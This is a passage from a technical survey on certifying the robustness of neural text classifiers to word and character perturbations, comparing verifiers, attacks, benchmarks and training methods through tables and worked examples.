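| 4 | GaLileo, rewritten | 16.5% | −0.216 | 0.471 | 1.82 |
| 4 | Vertex-Softmax | 18.0% | −0.202 | 0.456 | 0.03 |
| 16 | Wei and colleagues | 0.0% | −0.539 | 0.632 | 0.10 |
| 16 | GaLileo, rewritten | 0.2% | −0.460 | 0.553 | 19.23 |
| 16 | Vertex-Softmax | 0.7% | −0.428 | 0.521 | 0.03 |
| 128 | Wei and colleagues | 0.0% | −0.667 | 0.677 | 2.01 |
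| 128 | Vertex-Softmax | 0.0% | −0.532 | 0.543 | 0.08 |

Vertex-Softmax is the tightest and fastest method throughout. With 128 words, neither remaining method certifies anything, so only their proved margins show which is tighter. Handling the softmax exactly closes 13% of the gap between the bounds of Wei and colleagues and the attack results with 4 words, and 20% with 128. The rest of the gap comes from other parts of the verifier or from attacks that missed the worst input. On tiny problems where they could search a dense grid of inputs, Rezazadeh and Davoodi found that separate bounds on the values and on the layers after attention caused more slack than the softmax.

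Vertex-CROWN combines the exact softmax step with CROWN's bounds for the scores and values. None of its experiments use text. It raised the share of images certified at a pixel perturbation of 0.03 from CROWN's 20.3% to 77.8% for classifiers that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with each image cut into 16 patches. The gain was smaller for models with a residual connection and further layers after attention. The results for these models use the higher of the two verifiers' margin bounds for each rival class, which is sound because both bounds are sound. On clothing images from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, this combination raised the share certified at a perturbation of 0.02 from 5.6% to 14.0%.

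Branch-and-bound is a stronger baseline, and in principle it can recover the links between scores by splitting the region. With a limit of 600 seconds per input, it certified 12 of 24 inputs in one setting, while Vertex-CROWN certified 15. Branch-and-bound left 10 of the other 12 undecided, so a longer limit could put it ahead.

The time savings also depend on which steps are timed. On the small attention models, Vertex-CROWN takes 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per input, while alpha-CROWN takes 1.5 to 3.7. On a larger model for handwritten digits, the combined verifier takes 1.13 seconds per image, while CROWN alone takes 0.11. Sorting and checking the scores takes only 0.02% of the 1.13 seconds. The verifier spends almost all of that time computing the ranges and coefficients that the exact step needs.

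### How large a model can be

TinyBERT is the largest pretrained text classifier in these three papers. On two GPUs, the optimizing version of BuFFeT takes an average of almost 5 minutes to find one radius for the SST model and about 3 minutes for the Yelp model. The SST model has an accuracy of 80.9%, lower than the four other SST models in the same study, so its radii show what the verifier can handle but don't show how robust a well-tuned TinyBERT would be.

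Huang and colleagues stopped at three layers because of limited computing power. Rezazadeh and Davoodi used models with a single attention block and without layer normalization. Ataei certified GPT-2 small, but only one attention head at a time. Zhang, Huang and colleagues produced certificates for the whole of GPT-2, but these depend on a sampled error estimate, so they are not proofs.

Most of the text results concern a single changed word. Huang and colleagues also tested changes to two words, but considered the radii for more than three too small to compare methods. Even in these tests, the verifier must handle perturbed vectors at every position from the second layer on, because a change to one word affects all of them.

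### Shared benchmarks

The neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, runs all tools on the same problems each year. Each problem specifies a network, a region of inputs and a time limit, and a tool has to prove the required property or find a counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so one wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones. Tools get no extra points for finishing before the time limit. Because each region is fixed, the score reflects how many problems a tool solves, not how large a radius it could certify.

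The competition has included a text benchmark, safeNLP, since at least *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). The benchmark uses small feed-forward networks that classify sentence embeddings, so it doesn't test bounds on attention. Even so, the tools differ in which of its problems they can solve. In 2024, only two tools solved problem 252, in 9.9 and 18.2 seconds. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), six tools solved problem 298, but only three solved problem 319.

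The 2025 run times are a poor guide to a verifier's strength. One tool took 6.6 to 7.7 seconds on each problem it solved from 307 to 323, which suggests that it spent most of that time starting up. Another solved many of these problems in just over a second, but needed 19.5 seconds for problem 298 and failed on problem 319. Averaging run times over solved problems would make the second tool look better by excluding the hard problem it failed on.

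In 2026, safeNLP was again among the benchmarks, along with one for vision transformers. Alpha-beta-CROWN, which combines alpha-CROWN with branch-and-bound, came first among 13 tools. That ranking adds up scores from all benchmarks, most of which don't involve text.

The organizers also changed how they check counterexamples. They used to accept inputs that slightly violated the problem's constraints, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample just outside the allowed region. Ladner and colleagues now require the input to lie exactly inside the region. If the network's output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its counterexample can't be used to penalize a tool that claims a proof.

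Another weakness of these comparisons is that nobody knows the correct answer to most problems in advance. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built 225 problems whose robustness they could prove, and ran five verifiers on them. Seventeen of the problems use softmax attention, though not text. The highest attention score in each row leads by more than the perturbation can change, and a separate bound shows that the attention output can't move far enough to change the label. Alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT solved all 17, while Marabou and nnenum don't support such networks. PyRAT took an average of 6 seconds and the other two about 140. Because all three solved every problem, the problems can test whether a verifier handles attention but can't rank the three by tightness.

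Troxell and colleagues also computed exact radii for small ReLU networks and set the perturbation to 99.9% of the radius. No perturbation within that limit changes the label, but several verifiers reported one that did, mostly because of numerical tolerances. When the perturbation was set slightly above the exact radius instead, a popular verifier wrongly reported that some of the networks were robust because of a bug in how it combined conditions on the output. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

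## Bounds on accuracy at a fixed perturbation

A safe radius describes one text. To describe a classifier on a whole test set, many papers fix a perturbation set, such as all texts that listed synonym swaps can produce. They then ask on what share of the test texts the classifier gives the right label for every member of the set. This share is the robust accuracy. It usually takes too long to compute exactly, so researchers bound it from both sides:

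certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy.

Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly and that a verifier proves robust. Accuracy under attack is the share that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, and clean accuracy is its accuracy on unchanged texts. The difference between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is the certification gap, which is the share of undecided texts.

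### What the bracket hides

Suppose a classifier labels ten texts correctly, and each text has a lower bound of 0.07 and an upper bound of 1.1 on its radius. At a perturbation size of 0.05, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are both 100%. At 0.5 they are 0% and 100%, and at 1.2 they are both 0%. The radius bounds are the same in all three cases, so a small gap between the two accuracies may only reflect a very small or very large perturbation size, rather than a better verifier or attack.

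The count also doesn't reflect the margin by which a text passes. At a size of 0.05, a text with a certified radius of 0.051 counts as much as one with a radius of 5. A verifier that raises a text's bound from 0.049 to 0.051 therefore adds one text to the count, but raising a bound from 5 to 10 leaves the count unchanged.

Plotting certified accuracy against perturbation size restores this information. If misclassified texts count as having a radius of 0, the area under the curve equals the average certified radius. For two texts with certified radii of 0.1 and 0.3, the curve is at 100% up to 0.1 and at 50% from there to 0.3, so the area is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

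### Both ends for synonym swaps

Two papers at a 2019 conference introduced this kind of measurement for neural text classifiers. In one, Jia and colleagues allowed every word of a text to change at once. Each word could become any of up to eight neighbours in synonym-adjusted embeddings, unless the result was much less likely than the original under a language model.

Jia and colleagues took these lists from an earlier attack but fixed them in advance from the original text. The earlier attack recomputed the permitted swaps after every change, so one swap could allow or forbid another, and a word could drift from its original meaning over several swaps. Fixing the lists gave the verifier and the attack the same perturbation set, which is necessary for their two figures to be lower and upper bounds on the same accuracy.

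They computed the lower bound with IBP and the upper bound with a genetic attack. The test data were 1,000 IMDB reviews and 9,824 sentence pairs from SNLI, where the classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, only the second sentence could change. The bag-of-words models ignore word order when they combine the word vectors. Each cell gives certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, in percent.

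| Dataset, model | Standard training | Data augmentation | IBP training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 0.8 to 9.6 | 3.5 to 34.6 | 68.9 to 70.5 |
| IMDB, CNN | 0.1 to 7.9 | 0.3 to 35.2 | 74.2 to 75.0 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 0.0 to 6.9 | 0.0 to 33.0 | 63.0 to 64.7 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 2.3 to 40.5 | 7.7 to 68.5 | 72.7 to 75.0 |
| SNLI, attention | 1.4 to 40.3 | 1.4 to 70.8 | 72.4 to 73.7 |

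For the CNN with IBP training, only 8 of the 1,000 reviews remain undecided, so the bracket is 0.8 points wide. This is narrower than the sampling error, because an accuracy near 75% on 1,000 reviews has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The bracket therefore holds for these reviews but not for film reviews in general.

Bracket width alone is a poor measure of the verifier. For the CNN on IMDB, the bracket is 7.8 points wide after standard training and 34.9 after data augmentation, which adds four random variants of each text to the training data. IBP certifies almost nothing in either case. The bracket is narrower after standard training only because the attack succeeds on nearly every review. The ratio of certified accuracy to accuracy under attack avoids this problem. It is about 1% for both of these models and 99% for the model with IBP training.

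The two bounds also take very different amounts of time to compute. For the CNN with IBP training, Jia and colleagues computed all 1,000 certificates in 5 seconds, while the genetic attack ran for more than 3 hours.

### Training a model for its verifier

IBP training changes what the model minimizes. Ordinary training minimizes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is on a training text. IBP can also compute an upper bound on the loss over the whole perturbation set. Jia and colleagues minimize a weighted average of the two,

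(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × IBP bound on the worst loss,

where κ lies between 0 and 1. They start with boxes that contain only the original embeddings and let them grow to full size during training. When they used full-size boxes from the start, certified accuracy fell by 5 points.

The IBP bound is the true worst loss plus the slack in the verifier, and training can reduce either. The small ReLU network from the section on lower bounds shows how a model can reduce the slack without becoming more robust. Its margin is 2 + ReLU(z_1 + z_2) − ReLU(z_1 − z_2). At the input (1, 0) its exact L-infinity radius is 1, but IBP certifies only radii below 0.5. Compare it with a network whose margin is

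2 + 2 ReLU(z_2) − 2 ReLU(−z_2).

This equals 2 + 2z_2, which is also the old network's margin wherever z_1 is at least |z_2|. The exact radius at (1, 0) is again 1, but IBP now gives a lower bound of 2 − 2ε on the margin. This bound is positive for every ε below 1, so IBP certifies the full radius, compared with half of it for the old network. Tightness therefore depends on both the verifier and the model, and a figure measured on an IBP-trained model can't be carried over to an ordinary one.

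Compared with standard training, IBP training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% for the CNN on IMDB and from 83% to 79% for the bag-of-words model on SNLI. Each pass through the training data also took two to four times as long. The IBP-trained IMDB model reached only 86% accuracy on its own training texts, and making it deeper or wider did not help, so it was underfitting. Jia and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds or better optimization might recover some of the lost accuracy.

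The texts that the attack still succeeds on after IBP training are mostly borderline. Of the IMDB reviews that the IBP-trained CNN classified correctly before the attack but incorrectly after it, only 14% had received more than 70% confidence in the correct label before the attack. With standard training, 92% had.

### An exact figure between the two ends

When the upper and lower bounds are far apart, the results of Jia and colleagues don't show where between them the true robust accuracy lies. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) show where it lies for smaller perturbation sets. They allowed only a few changes per text, so a program could often try every allowed combination.

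In their character-level tests, each letter could change to one neighbouring letter on an American keyboard. The sentence "you've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, which gives 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951 variants with up to three typos. The largest set for any SST test sentence had 1,436,026 texts. In their word-level tests, words could change to synonyms with the same part of speech, and the largest set had 5,136 texts.

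A limit on the number of changes is awkward for IBP. The smallest box around all permitted texts also contains texts in which every word has changed. Huang and colleagues therefore build a different region for up to δ changes:

1. List all texts with a single change.
2. Move each of these points away from the original text until it is δ times as far away.
3. Take all weighted averages of the stretched points and the original.

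A text with δ changes is the average of its δ stretched points, so the region contains it. Suppose ten words each have one substitute. One of these substitutions lowers a neuron's input by 3, and each of the other nine lowers it by 1. Two changes can lower the input by at most 4. The stretched region allows a drop of 6, because it can use the strongest change twice, and the box allows a drop of 12. After the first layer, the method uses ordinary intervals.

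The table gives clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and exact robust accuracy, in percent. The attack is HotFlip, which uses the model's gradients to choose changes. Each SST text could have up to three changes, and each AG News text up to two.

| Dataset, changes | Training | Clean | Under attack | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, characters | Standard | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| SST, characters | Data augmentation | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
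| SST, characters | Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| SST, characters | IBP | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| SST, words | Standard | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| SST, words | Data augmentation | 85.4 | 72.7 | 71.6 |
| SST, words | Adversarial | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| SST, words | IBP | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
| AG News, characters | Standard | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| AG News, characters | Data augmentation | 88.4 | 77.5 | 72.0 |
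| AG News, characters | Adversarial | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| AG News, characters | IBP | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

The largest error is for the adversarially trained character model on SST, which keeps 74.9% accuracy under attack but has a robust accuracy of only 25.8%. Adversarial training adds attacked texts to the training data, and HotFlip generated those texts too, so the model probably became more robust to HotFlip than to typos. Even with a perfect verifier, the upper and lower bounds would have been 49 points apart, and a reader without the exact figure might well have blamed the verifier. HotFlip missed some simple changes. In the sentence about the million times, changing "seen" to "sern" flips the label from negative to positive.

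For models trained with IBP, accuracy under attack overestimates robust accuracy by at most 0.7 points, because the attack misses few texts that could be broken. According to Huang and colleagues, IBP also certifies about as many sentences on such a model as the exhaustive check does. IBP training therefore tightens both the upper and the lower bound. On models trained without it, IBP's bounds are very loose.

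The exact figures also help to separate robustness from ease of verification. On SST words, adversarial training gives 74.6% robust accuracy with no loss of clean accuracy. Compared with that model, IBP training raises robust accuracy by 1.9 points and lowers clean accuracy by 3.3 points, so its benefit here is mainly that it makes a quick proof possible. For typos on SST, IBP training raises robust accuracy from 25.8% to 73.1%, so the model itself becomes far more robust.

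### A certificate for character edits

Neither of these papers covers inserted or deleted characters, which change the length of the text. *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) covers them with a Lipschitz constant G, which here limits how much one edit can change the margin. The Levenshtein distance is the edit distance from the first section, counted in characters. As before, a text with margin g keeps its label at any distance below g/G.

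Their classifier turns each character into a vector, applies a convolution and a ReLU, adds up the results over all positions and computes a score for each class. They bound the effect of one edit layer by layer:

1. Inserting or deleting a character adds or removes one embedding, and replacing a character moves one. The change is at most M(E), the larger of the longest embedding and the greatest distance between two embeddings.
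2. A convolution of width q multiplies each vector by q different weight matrices. It can increase the total change at most by a factor M(K), the sum of the norms of these matrices.
3. The ReLU and the sum over positions cannot increase the change.
4. The margin changes at most by the remaining change times the dual norm of the difference between the two classes' weights.

Multiplying the factors gives

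G = ‖w_y − w_j‖ × M(K) × M(E),

where w_y and w_j are the weights of the predicted class and a rival. If the three factors are 2, 1.5 and 0.8, G is 2.4, and a margin of 6 certifies two edits because 6/2.4 = 2.5. The published formula rounds g/G down. If the ratio is exactly 2, however, two edits might bring the margin to zero, so strictly only one edit is certified.

With standard training, the constants on SST-2, a version of SST, ranged from 129 to 2,850 depending on the norm, which was too large for the method to certify anything. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide the output of every layer by that layer's constant during training, so that one edit can never change the margin by more than 1. They call the resulting method LipsLev.

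The table shows their results in percent, averaged over three trained models per row. Each row covers the first 1,000 test texts, except for Fake-News, which covers 50. The attack is Charmer, an earlier character-level attack by some of the same researchers. The exact column comes from checking every possible single edit.

| Dataset, norm | Clean | Attack, 1 edit | Exact, 1 edit | IBP, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | Attack, 2 edits | LipsLev, 2 edits |
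|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, L-infinity | 65.23 | 47.90 | 47.87 | 27.77 | 32.33 | 32.97 | 11.60 |
| AG News, L1 | 69.63 | 54.47 | 54.43 | 18.93 | 34.50 | 37.77 | 12.53 |
| AG News, L2 | 74.80 | 62.20 | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 | 46.47 | 13.93 |
| SST-2, L-infinity | 63.95 | 39.68 | 39.68 | 33.94 | 14.68 | 19.92 | 0.99 |
| SST-2, L1 | 69.69 | 45.26 | 45.22 | 19.00 | 18.69 | 26.11 | 1.83 |
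| SST-2, L2 | 69.95 | 48.81 | 48.78 | 16.06 | 14.57 | 30.70 | 0.73 |
| Fake-News, L-infinity | 100.00 | 86.67 | 86.67 | 85.33 | 85.33 | 76.00 | 68.67 |
| Fake-News, L1 | 98.00 | 92.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 91.33 | 79.33 | 75.33 |
| Fake-News, L2 | 98.00 | 88.67 | 88.67 | 87.33 | 87.33 | 78.00 | 71.33 |
| IMDB, L-infinity | 74.57 | 67.43 | 67.43 | 61.50 | 31.37 | 59.77 | 5.90 |
| IMDB, L1 | 69.57 | 61.17 | 61.00 | 47.30 | 28.73 | 52.20 | 6.80 |
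| IMDB, L2 | 60.60 | 46.87 | 46.73 | 37.57 | 8.67 | 35.10 | 0.87 |

For one edit, the attack's upper bound is at most 0.17 percentage points above the exact robust accuracy, so almost all of the gap between the upper and lower bounds comes from the verifiers. On AG News with the L2 norm, LipsLev certifies 38.80% of the texts, while 62.07% are robust. Which verifier is tighter depends on the model. LipsLev is tighter than IBP in all three rows for AG News, IBP is tighter on SST-2 and IMDB, and the two tie on Fake-News.

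LipsLev is much faster than the other methods. For the L2 model on AG News, it takes 0.0097 seconds per text, compared with 7.32 for the attack, 29.12 for the exhaustive check and 31.54 for IBP. IBP is slow here because it has to run every one-edit variant of a text through the convolution before forming intervals, and an AG News text can have up to 85,686 such variants. It therefore takes at least as long as the exhaustive check and proves less. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe LipsLev as four to seven orders of magnitude faster than IBP and the exhaustive check, but their reported times show it is between about 900 and 165,000 times faster, or three to five orders.

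For two edits, LipsLev is the only verifier that finishes. Its bracket on AG News with the L2 norm runs from 13.93% to 46.47%. The brackets on Fake-News are much narrower, perhaps because its texts are long. On a larger sample of 1,000 Fake-News texts, the L1 model has a certified accuracy of 88.93% for one edit and 4.27% for ten. On AG News and SST-2, the texts that LipsLev certifies are also longer on average than those it fails to certify. The same holds for the exhaustive check, so longer texts really are more robust to a single edit. The sum over positions may contribute, since a longer text can have a larger margin while the limit on one edit stays the same.

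The models with these certificates have much lower clean accuracy. On SST-2 validation data, the LipsLev models reached 63% to 67%, compared with 86% to 89% for standard training. A classifier that gives every text the more common label is robust to every perturbation and correct at least half the time on a two-class test set, so its certified accuracy is at least 50%. All the certified and exact accuracies for SST-2 are below 50%.

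As one alternative, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained ordinary models with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant. With a strong penalty and the L-infinity norm, a model had a clean accuracy of 56.2% and a certified accuracy of 55.7% on SST-2. The bracket is only half a point wide, but always choosing the more common label would also give 55.7% accuracy.

So far, the method covers only convolutional classifiers. Transformers have no finite global Lipschitz constant, and most first merge characters into tokens, so a single edit can change several tokens.

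### Attack results reported as certificates

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) bounds how fast each output can change with each input coordinate and penalizes these bounds during training. Its introduction claims a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, about 16.7 points above IBP. The results table gives the same 84.3% as accuracy under one attack, PSO, with 67.6% for the IBP-trained model. The figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, although "certified" implies a lower bound. In the same table, the model keeps only 76.8% accuracy under PWWS, which uses a different list of synonyms.

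Bouri and Saoud also state that the largest of their bounds is a Lipschitz constant in the L-infinity norm. This fails for the function x_1 + x_2, where both bounds are 1. Raising both inputs by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in the L-infinity norm, but it raises the output by 0.2. The correct constant is the sum of the bounds, 2, so a certified radius computed with 1 would be twice the true radius.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers may repeat the confusion. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) also limit the model's curvature and claim a certified robust accuracy of 90.7% on Yahoo questions, about 23.4 points above the earlier method. That implies a baseline of about 67.3%, which matches the earlier method's accuracy under the PSO attack. Certified accuracy also can't exceed clean accuracy, and no model in the 2025 paper had a clean accuracy above 74.7% on this dataset. Unless the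 new model is far more accurate, 90.7% can't be the certified share of all test texts.

### Certificates from random masking or deletion

The verifiers above analyse the inside of a network. Another family of methods only runs the classifier many times on randomly altered copies of the text, so it works with any architecture. Among the examples Abad Rocamora and colleagues list, a 2023 method masks random words, RS-Del (2023) deletes random parts of the text, and Text-CRS (2024) covers swapped, inserted, deleted and reordered words.

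With masking, the original classifier labels many copies of the input, each with all but a few random words hidden, and the most frequent label becomes the final prediction. The certificate applies to this averaged classifier, not the original one, so the upper bound on accuracy has to come from an attack on the averaged classifier.

Take a text of 20 words and keep 2 of them at random. Suppose all samples get the same label. If the true probability of that label is p, the chance that n samples all agree is pⁿ. For an error rate of 0.1%, the lower limit on p is the value at which this chance is 0.001:

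p = 0.001^(1/n).

This gives 0.933 for 100 samples and 0.993 for 1,000.

Suppose an attacker changes d of the 20 words. There are 190 pairs of kept words, and (20 − d)(19 − d)/2 of them contain no changed word. For those pairs, the masked text is the same, and so is its label. The probability of the label can therefore fall by at most the chance that at least one kept word was changed. If the lower limit minus this chance exceeds one half, the label remains the most frequent one.

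| Changed words | Pairs without a changed word | Chance that a kept word was changed | Remaining probability, 100 samples | Remaining probability, 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 0.368 | 0.565 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 105 | 0.447 | 0.486 | 0.546 |
| 6 | 91 | 0.521 | 0.412 | 0.472 |

With 100 samples, the method certifies 4 changed words, and with 1,000 it certifies 5. The model and the text are the same, so the gain comes only from more computation. Two such certificates are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of samples and the same error rate. For this text, 128 samples are enough to certify 5 words, but no number is enough for 6, because even a probability of 1 would leave only 0.479. A program could also run all 190 pairs and get the exact probability, but a text of 200 words with 20 kept has far too many combinations for that.

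Papers on these methods often call a certificate "tight" to mean that nobody could prove more from the class probabilities alone. Suppose all 190 word pairs from the original text get the label "positive", and a classifier outputs "negative" whenever a pair contains a changed word. After 6 changes, 99 of the 190 pairs contain a changed word, and the averaged label flips. Because such a classifier is possible, no method that uses only the probabilities can certify 6 words. But the classifier in use may keep its label under any change to all 20 words, so a certificate that is tight in this sense can still cover only a small part of the true radius.

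The error rate applies to each text separately. A rate of 0.1% allows up to about one wrong certificate per 1,000 texts on average, and a rate of 5% allows up to about 50. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound only with a stated probability.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared RS-Del with LipsLev on the same trained models. They ran RS-Del with an error rate of 5%, a 90% probability of deleting each character and 4,000 samples per certificate. For one edit with the L2 norm, RS-Del certified 22.40% on SST-2, against 14.57% for LipsLev, but only 4.60% on AG News, against 38.80%. It took 0.6 to 2.3 seconds per text and lowered clean accuracy on every dataset, for example from 74.80% to 48.20% on AG News. The models had not been trained on texts with most characters missing, which probably put RS-Del at a disadvantage.

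The IMDB results look unreliable. With the L-infinity norm, the averaged classifier had a clean accuracy of 6.90%, while guessing between two labels would give about 50%. Either the classifier declined to answer on most reviews or something went wrong in the test, so we can learn little about how tight the method is from the certified accuracy of 0.90% in that row.
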